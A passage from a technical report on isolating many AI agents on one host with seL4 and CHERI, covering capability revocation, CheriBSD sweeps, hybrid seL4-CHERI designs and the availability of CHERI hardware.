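On CheriBSD, the same agent could be a library compartment in a host process shared with 99 other agents. The steps are the same, but they rely on different components being correct.

| Step | What happens | Trusted component | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the package | the host checks the signature and requested permissions | package checker | a bug in the parser |
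| Allocate memory | the kernel returns a capability to a new region, and an allocator divides it | kernel and allocator | agents share a heap, so their blocks are mixed together |
| Load and link | the dynamic linker creates capabilities to code and variables | dynamic linker | a capability that is too broad |
| Grant capabilities | the host passes in buffers and sealed entry points | host program | a buffer that contains capabilities to other memory |
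| Start | the host calls the agent on a new thread | host program and kernel | a memory fault that ends the process for all 100 agents |
| Add a new tool | the linker loads a library, or a code generator writes instructions | linker or code generator | an executable capability in the wrong hands |
| Withdraw a permission | the function behind a sealed entry point refuses further calls | host program | a direct capability to a buffer, which still works |
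| Stop and reuse memory | the host stops the threads and unmaps the region | host program and kernel | a stopped thread that holds a lock other agents need |

A host that gives each agent a separate memory region can free all of a departing agent's blocks with one call. In a shared heap, it would have to find each of those blocks among the other agents'. Sharing a heap is an easy mistake to make, because most programs use one allocator for everything.

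Dynamic linking is more delicate than on an ordinary system because the linker creates authority as well as filling in addresses. CTSRD-CHERI's *Referential, spatial, and temporal safety* explains that the run-time linker sets the bounds on pointers to global variables. When the host loads a new tool as a library, the linker does the following:

1. It maps the library's code and data and receives capabilities to them.
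2. It reads a table in the library that lists the pointers the code needs, and creates a narrowed capability for each.
3. It connects calls to other libraries through trampolines, so that each call switches compartments.
4. It calls the library's start-up code inside the new compartment.

The table comes from the package, so an attacker may have written it. If the linker derives the pointers to the library's own variables from the capability covering that library, the processor blocks any pointer with wider bounds. If it derives them from one of its own broad capabilities, only the linker's checks can prevent a pointer into another agent's data.

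Replacing a library in use is harder than adding one because other compartments may hold sealed pointers to the old functions, which still lead to the old code. The host can avoid this by giving other compartments a pointer to a small forwarding function and changing that function's target during the update. It still has to wait for calls already running in the old version to return.

### Code generated at run time

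An agent that compiles a program needs new executable memory. So does any language runtime with a just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used code into machine instructions while the program runs. An agent that writes a script for an interpreter doesn't need it, because the interpreter reads the script as data.

On a CHERI processor, an instruction fetch requires a capability with the execute permission. Writing bytes into a buffer therefore doesn't make them runnable, and some component has to hold a capability that does. A careful code generator would work like this:

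1. It asks the kernel for a region that it may both write and execute, and keeps that capability private.
2. It derives a capability that can write to the region but not execute it, and gives this to the compiler.
3. The compiler writes the instructions. It can't embed capabilities among them as constants, because instructions are untagged data, so the generated code loads the pointers it needs from a separate table.
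4. The generator derives a capability that can execute the new function but not change it, and seals it as an entry point.
5. The agent receives the sealed entry point and calls it.

The generator should also remove the compiler's write access before the code runs, or the compiler could change the code after it has been checked. Revoking the compiler's copy of the write capability can be slow, so it is easier to unmap the code's memory from the compiler or end the compiler's process.

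The new code can access only memory reachable through its capabilities, but it can contain any instruction, including a system call. Native code written by an agent should therefore run in its own process, restricted through Capsicum, as should a library from an unknown author.

Language runtimes still need work to run fully on CHERI. *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa, 2026) describes a port of the standard Ruby interpreter that changed 464 lines in 40 files and passes 29,609 of 34,046 tests. The port leaves out the just-in-time compiler and the interface to native libraries, so a script that depends on either would run slowly or fail. An earlier port of JavaScriptCore, Apple's JavaScript engine, did include a just-in-time compiler.

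The Ruby port also shows why interpreters often hold broad capabilities. Ruby's memory manager finds live objects by scanning the stack, starting from the address of a local variable. On CHERI, that address has bounds that cover only the variable, so the scan fails at the second value. Liu and colleagues solved this by deriving the scan pointer from the stack pointer, which covers the whole stack. They also left each Ruby object's pointer with access to the heap page around it. A bug in the interpreter could therefore still damage neighbouring objects, although recompiling the interpreter for CHERI contains larger errors.

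### How CheriBSD finds old capabilities

CHERI has no equivalent of seL4's derivation tree, so software has to search memory for copies of a capability. *Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024) explains that CHERI's designers left out such a record for performance and compatibility with modern processors. *PICASSO* contrasts CHERI with older machines that looked up capabilities in a protected table. Those machines could revoke a capability by changing one entry, but the table added overhead to memory accesses.

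CheriBSD has included the method from *Cornucopia Reloaded* since version 23.11, and CheriBSD's *Userlevel heap temporal memory safety (experimental)* gives its status in the title. It works as follows:

1. When a program frees a block, the allocator puts the block in quarantine and marks it in a bitmap with one bit for every 16 bytes. It doesn't reuse the block yet.
2. When the quarantine exceeds a set limit, the kernel starts a sweep. In the experiments, the limit was a quarter of the total heap and at least 8 MiB.
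3. The kernel briefly stops the program's threads. It checks the capabilities in their registers, and any that the kernel is holding for the program, and clears the tags of those that refer to quarantined blocks. It also flips one bit in each core.
4. The threads resume. Each page has a matching bit in the page tables, which is now out of date. When a thread tries to load a capability from such a page, the processor raises an exception. The kernel then checks the whole page, updates its bit and lets the load continue.
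5. A background thread checks the remaining pages.
6. When every page is up to date, the allocator can reuse the blocks that were in quarantine before the sweep began. Blocks freed during the sweep wait for the next one.

The exception in step 4 is called a load barrier. It prevents a thread from loading an old capability from a page the sweep hasn't reached. The previous version had no load barriers, so it had to stop the program at the end of each sweep to recheck pages that had changed during the sweep. Its median pauses on Morello were up to 30 milliseconds. With load barriers, pauses in single-threaded programs were almost always tens of microseconds, and the median pause in a test with several threads was 323 microseconds.

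### What a sweep does and doesn't withdraw

The method makes memory safe to reuse, which is a weaker goal than withdrawing a permission. A program can keep using a freed block until the sweep reaches the program's capability for it. Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling CHERI Use-After-Free Protection to Millions of Allocations*, ran a standard set of programs that use memory after freeing it. CheriBSD's default settings caught none of them, because the programs never allocated the memory again. A setting that starts a sweep after every free caught them all, but ran more slowly. Freeing the buffer is therefore not enough if an agent should lose access to a document as soon as its task ends.

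A sweep also selects capabilities by the memory they refer to, regardless of who holds them. If agents A and B both have a capability to the same buffer, a sweep to revoke B's also revokes A's. On seL4, the launcher can revoke B's capability alone if it derived A's and B's separately. Filardo and colleagues say that CHERI would need additional software for such selective revocation. One old solution is a caretaker, a small trusted object between the holder and the resource. B receives a sealed entry point to its own caretaker, and the host withdraws access by switching the caretaker off. B has to call the caretaker whenever it wants the data, which is slower than reading the buffer directly.

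The bitmap needs protection too. A compartment with unrestricted access to it might unmark a block and so keep a capability that the sweep should have removed. Cornucopia's design therefore requires a special permission to change the bitmap, which the allocator removes from every capability it hands out. Filardo and colleagues bypassed this control in their experiments for convenience. An operator who runs agents that distrust one another in the same process should confirm that the control is switched on.

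### What sweeping costs

The slowdown varied widely between programs around the average reported earlier. On Morello, the two worst programs in a standard benchmark slowed by 23% and 29%. A server built with gRPC, a library for remote calls, lost 13% of its throughput. The slowest 1% of its calls took at least twice as long as before, and the slowest 0.1% took almost ten times as long, partly because some calls waited through two sweeps.

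Programs that allocate and free memory quickly trigger the most sweeps. A PostgreSQL database server with a 23 MiB heap needed nearly fifteen sweeps a second, while an XML processor with a 625 MiB heap needed about one every two seconds. An agent's tools could need sweeps at any rate in this range.

Quarantine also uses memory, the resource agents run out of first. Gülmez and colleagues measured an average of 34% more memory use on a standard benchmark and 99% more for SQLite. If an agent's 512 MB were all heap and quarantine added a third, each agent would need about 170 MB more, and the host would need about 17 GB more.

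*PICASSO*, their alternative design, adds a limited form of the old table. Each allocation gets one of about two million identifiers, and its capabilities carry that identifier. When the program frees the allocation, the allocator marks the identifier as invalid, and the processor refuses every capability that carries it. The program can reuse the memory at once, and a sweep is needed only when identifiers run short. Memory use rose by 8% on the benchmark and not at all for SQLite. PostgreSQL lost 6% of its throughput, compared with 23% under CheriBSD's method. These results come from a prototype on a reprogrammable chip, so they are better evidence for the approach than for the performance of a future product.

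CHERIoT also cuts off access at once, but its method depends on memory being small. Whenever a program loads a capability, a circuit called the load filter checks a bit for the memory that the capability refers to, and clears the capability's tag if the program has freed that memory. A hardware revoker searches the rest of memory in the background. Amar and colleagues say it takes about 1.5 milliseconds to sweep 1 MiB at 250 MHz. At that rate, sweeping the reference host's 51 GB would take over a minute. The filter would also need about 800 MB of fast memory beside the processor, at one bit for every eight bytes.

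### Removing one 512 MB agent

On seL4, the work depends mainly on page size. seL4's developers don't appear to have published timings for revoking this much memory, so the estimates below again assume 1,000 cycles per deletion. The CHERI estimates assume the processor can read memory at 10 GB/s.

| Arrangement | Work | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 4 KB pages | delete 131,072 page capabilities | 52 milliseconds |
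| seL4, 2 MB pages | delete 256 page capabilities | 0.1 milliseconds |
| CHERI, 100 agents in one address space | read up to 51 GB | 5 seconds |
| CHERI, one agent's own address space | read up to 512 MB | 50 milliseconds |
| CHERI, ending an agent's own process | free its pages | no sweep |

Even the slower seL4 figure is acceptable, because ten removals a minute with 4 KB pages would take less than 1% of a core. The kernel can pause between deletions to handle interrupts. Large pages still help, although a small tool in a 2 MB page wastes most of it. With either page size, the kernel must also clear the old contents before reusing the memory, which takes about another 50 milliseconds at the same memory speed.

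The five-second sweep is a more serious problem. If the host swept after every removal, it would start a new sweep every six seconds and read memory almost continuously. The assumed speed may also be optimistic for Morello. In the gRPC test, sweeping a process with a heap of about 340 MiB took 86 milliseconds while the sweep competed with the server for processor time. That is roughly 4 GB/s. At that speed, sweeping 51 GB would take about 12 seconds, and the host would fall behind the removals.

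The host can shorten a sweep by skipping pages that have never held capabilities, which may include much of an agent's text and file data. Load barriers let the other agents keep working during the sweep, though the sweep still takes processor time and memory bandwidth from them. The host can also sweep less often by removing several agents before each sweep.

The host can reuse a removed agent's physical memory before a sweep. It unmaps the agent's region, and any access through an old capability then faults. Filardo and colleagues extended CheriBSD to quarantine the unmapped addresses until a sweep has removed the old capabilities, but they didn't measure this extension. Addresses are usually plentiful. At 14,400 removals a day, a 128 TB address space would last more than two weeks without reusing any. On a RISC-V processor with 39-bit addresses, programs get only 256 GB, which would last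 less than an hour at that rate.

Sharing one address space has two drawbacks that unmapping doesn't remove. Agents free memory while they run, and a sweep for one agent has to search the memory of all 100. CheriBSD's method also blocks `fork`, the usual Unix call for starting a process, during most of a sweep. If a host starts 58 short-lived processes a second from that address space, almost 300 would be waiting to start after `fork` had been blocked for five seconds.

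With a separate process for each agent, a sweep covers at most one agent's 512 MB and delays only that agent's new processes. Removing the whole agent needs no sweep, because its capabilities are meaningless in another address space and CheriBSD doesn't let shared files carry them between processes. However, memory that a process shares with a child created through `fork` can carry valid capabilities, so the launcher has to end an agent's child processes along with the agent.

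## Using both kinds of capability in one system

Giving each agent its own process on CheriBSD keeps sweeps short but relies on the whole FreeBSD kernel to isolate the agents. The hybrid design keeps the CHERI processor and replaces that kernel with seL4. *seL4 on Arm Morello* (Atkins and Atkins, 2023) describes the usual division of labour, in which seL4 prevents processes from interfering with each other's memory and time, and CHERI guards against a process misusing its own memory.

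They expect the kernel itself to gain little from CHERI, because it already has a proof of correctness. They would compile system servers and applications as pure-capability code, because these usually have no such proof. For low-level servers that are hard to compile that way, they suggest CHERI hybrid mode or Rust. A DARPA-funded team chose a similar arrangement for its own port to Morello. In that port, seL4 manages the page tables, the processor checks pointers, and separate security services manage permissions at a higher level.

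### Boundaries for one agent

Suppose an agent consists of a Python runtime, an image parser written in C, and a tool that the agent has just written and compiled. A hybrid system could divide them like this:

```
seL4 kernel
├── agent's process    (endpoints: files, mail, process server)
│   ├── Python runtime and framework
│   └── CHERI compartment: image parser
├── tool's process     (endpoint: one input file, read only)
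│   └── generated tool
├── file server
├── mail server
└── process server
```

The runtime and the parser share an address space because the runtime calls the parser often and passes it large buffers. The generated tool runs in its own process because its code may be malicious, and Guzairov and colleagues found that simple bugs can let malicious code bypass compartments.

| Event | What stops it |
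|---|---|
| The parser overruns its buffer | the processor |
| A hijacked parser reads a password in the runtime's memory | the processor, because the parser has no capability to it |
| The generated tool reads the agent's memory | the page tables, which seL4 controls |
| The generated tool calls the mail server | the kernel, which finds an empty slot |
| A hijacked parser calls the mail server | nothing, if it runs on the runtime's thread |

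The last row applies when the runtime calls the parser as an ordinary function, so the parser runs on the runtime's thread and shares its capability space. A hijacked parser can then put the mail server's slot number in a register and make the system call. CHERI doesn't stop this, because the parser never touches memory outside its bounds.

The designer can fix this by giving the parser its own thread, whose capability space contains only the endpoint on which it receives work. This achieves little on an ordinary processor, where threads can overwrite each other's data, but on a CHERI processor the parser's thread can't write outside its compartment. The two mechanisms together can therefore give parts of one program different permissions to use outside services, which neither does well alone. The drawback is that each call to the parser becomes a kernel message instead of a compartment switch.

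### Agrawal's port of seL4 to Morello

Agrawal did much of the early work on the hybrid design as an intern at Arm Research in summer 2022. He and another developer spent about four months on the port and changed about 500 lines of code, about 30% of them in Arm assembly. The kernel has about 10,000 lines and the user-level code another 50,000.

He planned three stages. The port would first run programs compiled in CHERI hybrid mode, then pure-capability programs, and finally he would explore whether CHERI capabilities could stand in for seL4's own. He completed the first stage, which required the following changes to the kernel:

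1. It switches on Morello's new instructions, which would otherwise all fail.
2. It configures memory so that programs can load and store capabilities.
3. It saves and restores 128-bit registers when it switches threads. If it saved only 64 bits, a program would lose its pointers' bounds after every interruption.
4. It handles the new registers in system calls.
5. It sets two capabilities when it starts a process, one limiting which code the process can run and the other limiting what its plain addresses can reach.
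6. It passes part of its own all-powerful CHERI capability to the new process.

Agrawal tested the port on an emulator that doesn't reproduce a processor's timing, so he has no performance figures.

Agrawal also had to decide which component should hold the CHERI capability that covers all virtual addresses. CheriBSD keeps it in the kernel. He gave it to the root task, because that task already receives the seL4 capabilities to all memory that the kernel doesn't use. This follows seL4's design, but it gives even more authority to a program that should do as little as possible.

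Sealing also needed a change. CheriBSD divides the numbers used for sealing into two ranges, one for the kernel and one for user programs. On seL4, system servers run as user programs, so Agrawal wanted at least three ranges. Otherwise, an agent might be able to seal a pointer with a file server's number and pass it off as one of the server's tokens.

### Why a CHERI capability can't replace a seL4 one

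Agrawal decided against the third stage because he concluded that the two kinds of capability are fundamentally different. A program can't use a thread or an endpoint by loading bytes from an address.

Revocation would also become harder. If the launcher gave agent A its mail permission as a CHERI capability, the system would have to search the agent's 512 MB of memory to withdraw it, instead of following seL4's derivation tree. To find out which agents could send mail, an auditor would have to search every agent's memory in the same way, because there would be no capability tables to read.

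Agrawal does suggest letting programs refer to seL4 slots through sealed CHERI capabilities instead of plain numbers. He doesn't discuss compartments here, but the change could solve the parser's problem without a second thread. The runtime would hold a sealed capability for the mail server's slot, the parser would hold none, and the kernel would refuse a plain number. Agrawal also suggests using sealed capabilities to pass control from the kernel to user programs. He doubts whether either change would make the system faster, and he wonders whether blurring the boundary between kernel and user code would turn seL4 into a system with a single address space.

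### Sending a pointer to another process

A conventional kernel such as CheriBSD's doesn't need to let processes send each other pointers. But on seL4, most services are processes, so a message may be the only way for a program to receive a pointer it needs. Agrawal's *Some questions about porting seL4 to CHERI(Morello)* gives the example of a memory server. A program requests memory, and the server maps some into the program's address space and returns the address. In pure-capability code, that address has to be a CHERI capability.

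But the same addresses refer to different memory in different processes. Suppose agent A sends agent B a capability to a document at addresses 8,000,000 to 8,001,000, and B keeps its signing key at those addresses in its own process. If B's code uses the capability to read the document and summarises the result for A, it reads the key instead and discloses it. Every check passes because the capability is genuine and the access is within its bounds.

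Two processes can also do this deliberately. Suppose a launcher places a trusted monitor in B's address space to log what B's code does, and gives that code a CHERI capability that excludes the log.

| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses its code may use | 4–5 million | 0–4 million |
| What is at 4–5 million | A's own buffers | the monitor's log |
| Addresses its code may use after A sends B a copy | 4–5 million | 0–5 million |

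B's code can now change the log, even though the launcher withheld that access. No instruction widened a capability, so none broke the processor's rules. Agrawal warns about this kind of collusion.

B still can't read A's memory, because seL4's page tables apply to every access. If B's code already had a capability to all of B's address space, A's copy would give it no extra access. The attack therefore matters only where CHERI divides a process internally, which is what a hybrid system uses CHERI for.

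Agrawal proposes fixing this with a new permission on seL4's endpoint capabilities that controls whether CHERI capabilities can be transferred through the endpoint. The kernel already copies each message, so it could block a transfer by clearing the tags as it copies. B would then receive the number 4,000,000 as data and couldn't use it as a pointer. On the agent host, the agents' endpoint capabilities to each other and to the mail server would lack this permission. The memory server would need it to send replies, which are safe because the server creates each capability for the recipient's own addresses. Atkins and Atkins add that the programs that load processes and handle their faults also need to exchange CHERI capabilities.

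Even with the permission, a faulty memory server could still send a CHERI capability that was too broad, because the permission allows all CHERI capabilities or none. Two processes could also bypass the endpoint by putting the capability in a page of memory they share. To prevent that, the launcher has to map shared pages so that they can hold data but not valid capabilities. A CHERI processor has settings for this in its page tables, and *CHERI-seL4* (Almatary and Watson, 2024) includes access to those settings among the changes its kernel needs.

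Moving services out of the kernel also weakens one of CHERI's protections against confused deputies. CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use* explains that a kernel can avoid overrunning a program's buffer by working through the program's own capability. A file server on seL4 can't do this, because the agent's capability refers to addresses in the agent's own address space. The server has to write to a shared page through its own mapping. If it uses a capability that covers only that page, an overrun can't reach other agents' files, but it can still damage other data that the server and the agent keep on the page.

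### CHERI-seL4 and CHERI-Microkit

Almatary and Watson took the port further and submitted their changes to the seL4 project. In their design, all user programs are pure-capability code, but the kernel can be compiled in either CHERI hybrid mode or pure-capability mode. The hybrid kernel needs fewer changes, and its record of each seL4 capability stays the same. The pure-capability kernel stores CHERI pointers inside those records, so most of its objects grow. But Almatary and Watson find the pure-capability kernel easier to port and to reason about, because it rarely has to build a CHERI capability from a plain number. By October 2024, their pure-capability version passed all of seL4's standard tests.

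University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4* describes two released variants, which between them run on more than ten platforms.

| | Research prototype | Community version |
|---|---|---|
| Developed by | Capabilities Limited | CHERI Alliance |
| Purpose | to explore design choices | to encourage adoption, with few kernel changes |
| Features | both kernel modes, and CHERI capabilities in messages | simplified CHERI support, with Microkit and exercises |
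| Processors | Morello and two versions of CHERI for RISC-V | Morello and the draft RISC-V standard |
| Status | no longer maintained | maintained, experimental |

An operator starting now would use the community version. It comes with CHERI-Microkit, a version of the Microkit framework that can run plain C, pure-capability C and Rust programs in separate processes on one machine. According to the CHERI Alliance, its first release ran on an emulator, on Codasip's X730 and on two research cores. The kernel is supposed to stay unchanged when a builder switches CHERI off.

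Native seL4 programs get spatial safety, which stops a pointer from leaving its bounds, and referential safety, which stops a program from forging a pointer. They don't yet have compartments or protection against the use of freed memory, because nobody has supplied the software that both need. For now, the parser in the diagram above has to run in its own seL4 process instead of a compartment. CHERI-Microkit, like the original Microkit, fixes its components when the system is built, so it can't load agents added later.

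### CheriBSD and Linux as guests

An operator can avoid both limits by running a complete operating system in a virtual machine on CHERI-seL4. Cambridge says guests such as CheriBSD can use all of CHERI's features, including compartments and protection for freed memory. They can also start new programs in the usual way.

*Poster highlights* (Eftimakis, 2025) summarises a demonstration of this on Morello, which Almatary presented in November 2025. CheriBSD and a CHERI version of Linux ran side by side, with seL4 isolating them from each other. The programs managing the virtual machines were also memory-safe. The two guests' kernels needed small changes, but the millions of lines of C and C++ that run on them did not have to be rewritten. Cambridge calls the work early research and a proof of concept, and neither source reports performance measurements.

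On the agent host, a builder could define a fixed number of CheriBSD guests and run one agent in each. A program inside each guest would load the agent's tools, and the operator would reset the guest before giving it to another agent. This would provide every boundary in the diagram except the one around the generated tool. The guest's FreeBSD kernel would instead keep that tool out of the agent's memory. An attacker who took over the kernel could reach that agent's data but no other agent's. This design would use more memory, since 100 agents would need 100 copies of FreeBSD.

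There are few signs of progress since the demonstration. The seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit programme has no talk on CHERI-seL4 and mentions CHERI only in a training organisation's plans for a starter platform. Cambridge still describes the modified kernel as experimental and says it isn't formally verified or part of the official seL4 code. The Capable Hub lists a July 2025 release built on a development version of seL4 from that May. seL4 has had several releases since, so an operator should check which of their security fixes the CHERI version includes.

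Wind River may provide a commercial alternative. *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (Oliver, 2026) reports that the company is porting its VxWorks operating system and Helix hypervisor to CHERI on RISC-V, having already ported both to Morello. Both are for safety-critical embedded machines, and neither has seL4's proofs.

### What an operator gives up without the proofs

The strongest objection to the hybrid design is that it discards seL4's main advantage, its formal verification. Agrawal says his changes invalidated the verification and that he doesn't know how much work restoring it would take. Almatary and Watson expect a kernel in CHERI hybrid mode to break fewer of the proofs than a pure-capability one. They plan a single code base that keeps every existing guarantee when CHERI is off. This helps seL4's other users, but an operator who wants both kinds of capability has to switch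 CHERI on and may lose some of those guarantees.

How much this matters depends on what the operator would otherwise run. seL4's proofs don't cover multicore builds, so an operator who needs a multicore kernel would have to do without them anyway. An operator who would otherwise run single-core machines with a verified configuration would lose much more. Almatary and Watson still listed multicore support as future work in 2024, so an operator should test it before relying on it.

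The change is small, which is somewhat reassuring. By the rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, Agrawal's 500 new lines would contain about one. seL4's developers proved the other 9,500 or so lines correct, and most of those still behave as before. But the new lines save registers and switch between threads, so a mistake there could give one agent's pointers to another, whereas a bug in a 500-line file server would expose only the files.

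In return, the operator gets bounds checks in the tool servers, the launcher and the runtimes. On most agent hosts, these programs are more likely than the kernel to expose an agent's data, and many are written in C. I expect CHERI to be the better choice on a host with a lot of C code that has not been proved correct, if there is no other way to protect that code.

### Almatary's case for existing C code

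Almatary argues in *CHERI-seL4* that CHERI is the only practical way to protect much existing C code. seL4 could isolate the parts of a large C program, but someone would have to understand the whole program, decide where to divide it, move each part into its own process, and replace the function calls between parts with messages. Rewriting the program in Rust takes people who know both Rust and seL4, and they may introduce new bugs. With CHERI, he says, cleanly written C needs almost no changes. His examples are BusyBox, a collection of small Unix tools, and an Amazon update program with more than 100,000 lines.

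He also expects compartments to limit the damage from bugs that nobody has found yet. His evidence is *CompartOS* (2022), a system he helped to develop for embedded devices. It put each library of the Amazon program in a compartment without changing the source code. When an attack exploited a known flaw in the network library, the program's secret keys stayed safe, and the system could partly restart the library while everything else kept running.

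This is good evidence for compartments, but CompartOS ran on FreeRTOS, a small embedded operating system, and native programs on CHERI-seL4 don't have compartments yet. The claim about recompiling holds for ordinary applications such as the KDE desktop. LWN reports that porting KDE to CHERI changed only 0.02% of the code. The claim applies less well to the language runtimes that agents depend on. Almatary concedes that he is "of course, biased" about whether the benefits justify the cost.

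His argument that CHERI helps developers find bugs holds even for an operator who never deploys it. Compiling a program for CHERI produces warnings about risky uses of pointers, and running it on a CHERI processor exposes overruns that ordinary tests miss. Once developers fix these bugs, the program can run on an ordinary processor. An operator could therefore test tool servers on a CHERI machine and run them in production on a verified build of seL4.

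### Keeping two sets of permissions consistent

In a hybrid system, an agent can use a page only if seL4 has mapped it and the agent's code holds a CHERI capability to it. When the two disagree, the stricter one normally wins, so most mistakes cause a crash and not a leak. Reused addresses are an exception:

1. The launcher maps a page with a document at address 6,000,000 in the agent's address space. The runtime passes the parser a CHERI capability to it.
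2. The task ends, and the launcher deletes the seL4 capability through which it mapped the page. The page disappears from the agent's address space, and any attempt to read it now faults.
3. The launcher maps a different page at the same address, with a password that only the runtime should see.
4. The parser's old CHERI capability still has its tag and still covers 6,000,000, so the parser can read the password.

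seL4 handled the pages correctly, and CHERI handled the pointers correctly. The leak came from the launcher, which didn't account for old pointers when it reused the address. A sweep between the second and third steps would have removed the parser's capability, but native programs on CHERI-seL4 have no sweeps yet. The launcher can instead avoid reusing an address until the process ends, which is affordable because addresses are plentiful.

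The second step works only for whole pages, so a document that the launcher may need to withdraw shouldn't share a page with anything else.

### Rust, WebAssembly and smaller processes

Both main alternatives to the hybrid design keep the ordinary seL4 kernel, along with whatever proofs cover it. Rust prevents most memory errors at compile time, and CHERI catches them at run time. Almatary and Watson object that Rust programs can contain unsafe code, that their compiler and libraries have to be trustworthy, and that third-party libraries, especially cryptographic ones, are hard to rewrite. LLVM's *Rust or CHERI?* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, presents Rust and CHERI as complementary, with CHERI checking the unsafe code that the Rust compiler can't check.

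These objections are much stronger for old code than for new. A 500-line file server is small enough to write in Rust from the start. The seL4 Foundation's summit programme describes a satellite platform whose operating system and applications are written in Rust and run on seL4. The same project is adding a virtual machine for older flight software, so developers can move it over one application at a time. That supports Almatary's point about old code, but it also shows that old code can run beside Rust without a CHERI processor.

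WebAssembly covers more of what agents do. The image parser and the generated tool could each run as a WebAssembly module inside a seL4 process. An overrun in the parser could still corrupt the parser's own memory, but if that memory contains only one image and its decoded copy, an attacker could steal little. The Python runtime is harder to protect this way because many Python packages include native code. So CHERI's clearest advantage is for large runtimes and native libraries that nobody will rewrite and that don't compile to WebAssembly.

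Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel when you have seL4?*, rejects the special hardware. He points out that protection within an address space works only on recent processors and differs between architectures. He advises running Linux in user mode on seL4 and dividing it into modules separated by ordinary page tables. He says the kernel's overhead is then negligible.

The earlier estimates support Heiser for agents calling tool servers, since messages used a fraction of a percent of one core. For libraries that a program calls millions of times a second, though, messages would use more processor time than compartment switches. Page tables also can't stop an overrun inside a module. Heiser would presumably answer that the modules should be small, which limits the damage but requires someone to divide the code.

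### Signs of a bad combination

A hybrid system can have more overhead than a hardware-only or software-only design without being any safer. A diagram of the system's processes, compartments and shared memory shows most of the problems below.

| Sign | Why it is a problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' runtimes are ordinary code on a CHERI processor | the kernel has lost its proofs, and the runtimes' pointers have no bounds | recompile the runtimes, or return to ordinary seL4 |
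| Agents A and B run in one CheriBSD guest | the FreeBSD kernel separates them, and seL4 doesn't | one guest for each agent |
| One server process holds both agents' data | a bug in its logic exposes both, even if every pointer is valid | a small copy of the server for each agent |
| A compartment shares a thread with code that can send mail | the compartment can send mail too | a separate thread or process |
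| Agents can send each other CHERI capabilities | they can bypass the limits inside their own processes | remove the permission from their endpoints, and keep capabilities out of shared pages |
| The launcher reuses addresses while old pointers survive | a cancelled pointer works again on new data | use fresh addresses, or sweep first |
| A compartment surrounds a program already alone in its process | it adds a second check against the same attack | remove the compartment |

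Duplicate checks are harder to recognise than the other problems because two layers of protection look safer than one. A designer can test each boundary by naming an attack that would succeed without it. For a file server in its own process, the bounds on its pointers pass this test because, without them, an attacker could take over the server with a malformed request, and the process boundary wouldn't protect the server's files. A compartment around the whole server fails the test because an attacker who controls the server already has everything in the process.

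## Making the choice for a given machine

Processor availability comes first, because the best design may need a processor that nobody sells. In 2026, availability rules out hardware capabilities for most servers and limits which hardware can run seL4.

### CHERI processors on sale

CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Products* listed the following hardware as released in spring 2026.

| | Small embedded devices | Systems that run Linux or FreeBSD |
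|---|---|---|
| Finished chip | ICENI, from SCI Semiconductor | none |
| Core design for chipmakers | CHERIoT-Ibex | Codasip X730 |
| Development board | Sonata | Morello, X730 Evaluation Kit |

The main obstacle for anyone hosting agents is the lack of an available chip. Arm made only a limited number of Morello boards, and the X730 is a design that another company has to build into a chip. lowRISC's *CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* announces an open design for processors that run full operating systems, but this design also needs a manufacturer.

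ICENI's supply is uncertain too. In November 2025, CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) said that the first chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would begin in 2026. In April, Finney's *CHERI Adoption Study* (2026) still called ICENI a prototype. Its interim results also put the shortage of chips, including those that can run Linux, first among the obstacles to adoption. A buyer should ask SCI for a quantity and a delivery date.

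CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption* (2026) describes most users as still evaluating the technology, building prototypes or running early pilots. One small exception is the University of Cambridge's CHERI Research Centre, which serves its website from a Morello machine running CheriBSD and a compartmentalised web server. This shows that a Morello board can handle a steady workload when CHERI's own developers maintain it.

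### The RISC-V standard and CHERI-Linux

RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, hasn't finished its CHERI standard. In May 2026 the draft was "stable", meaning that any change was still possible but only limited ones were expected. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* lists the remaining steps as a two-week internal review, a freeze, a 30-day public review, and approval by a technical committee and then the board. Malenko (2026) said in *CHERI Insights*, a February talk, that ratification would come soon, but in late June the organization's *Ratified ISA Extensions* still had no CHERI entry.

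Until the draft is ratified, an operator who buys a CHERI chip may have to recompile everything for the next one. The risk is greater for a hybrid design that runs CheriBSD in virtual machines, because CHERI's hypervisor support is still experimental in the draft. Mainstream compiler support is also at an early stage. LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026), a change from late May, lets LLVM's assembler handle most of the basic CHERI instructions, but compiling C for CHERI still requires the separate CHERI version of the compiler.

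CHERI-Linux would help agents more than CheriBSD does, since their tools are written for Linux. Edge (2025), in *CHERI with a Linux on top*, reports on a talk by Carl Shaw of Codasip. By August 2025, Shaw's team had a recent Linux kernel running as pure-capability code, with working networking and USB. The kernel didn't yet pass all the standard tests, and work on compartments was only starting. Programs had to use musl, a small C library, instead of the GNU library that most Linux distributions use, so packages built for those distributions wouldn't run unchanged. The project may have advanced since then, so an operator should try the agents' tools in an emulator.

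Shaw also said that the X730 runs CHERI code less than 5% slower than ordinary code. This is the vendor's own figure, but if independent tests confirm it, it would be a much better starting estimate for new hardware than the 28% slowdown on a shipped Morello.

### Running seL4 on a server

seL4 needs no special processor, but servers start up differently from the embedded boards it mostly runs on. In the seL4 Foundation's summit programme, Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality explains that the x86 kernel has to start in the processor's 32-bit protected mode, as it does under the GRUB boot loader. Modern server firmware leaves the processor in 64-bit mode. On Arm, developers fix the kernel's map of physical memory when they compile it, whereas an Arm server reports its memory only when it starts. Schwyn proposes that a small program should run first and hand the kernel a list of the machine's resources.

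A virtual machine is still the practical way to run ordinary applications. Bill Nguyen of UNSW Sydney reports in the same programme that LionsOS can now boot Windows and desktop versions of Linux on x86. An accelerator is harder to support, because its maker usually writes drivers only for Linux and Windows. The operator would have to give the whole device to one guest and rely on the unverified IOMMU support to confine it.

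### Fifteen teams and a year with CHERI

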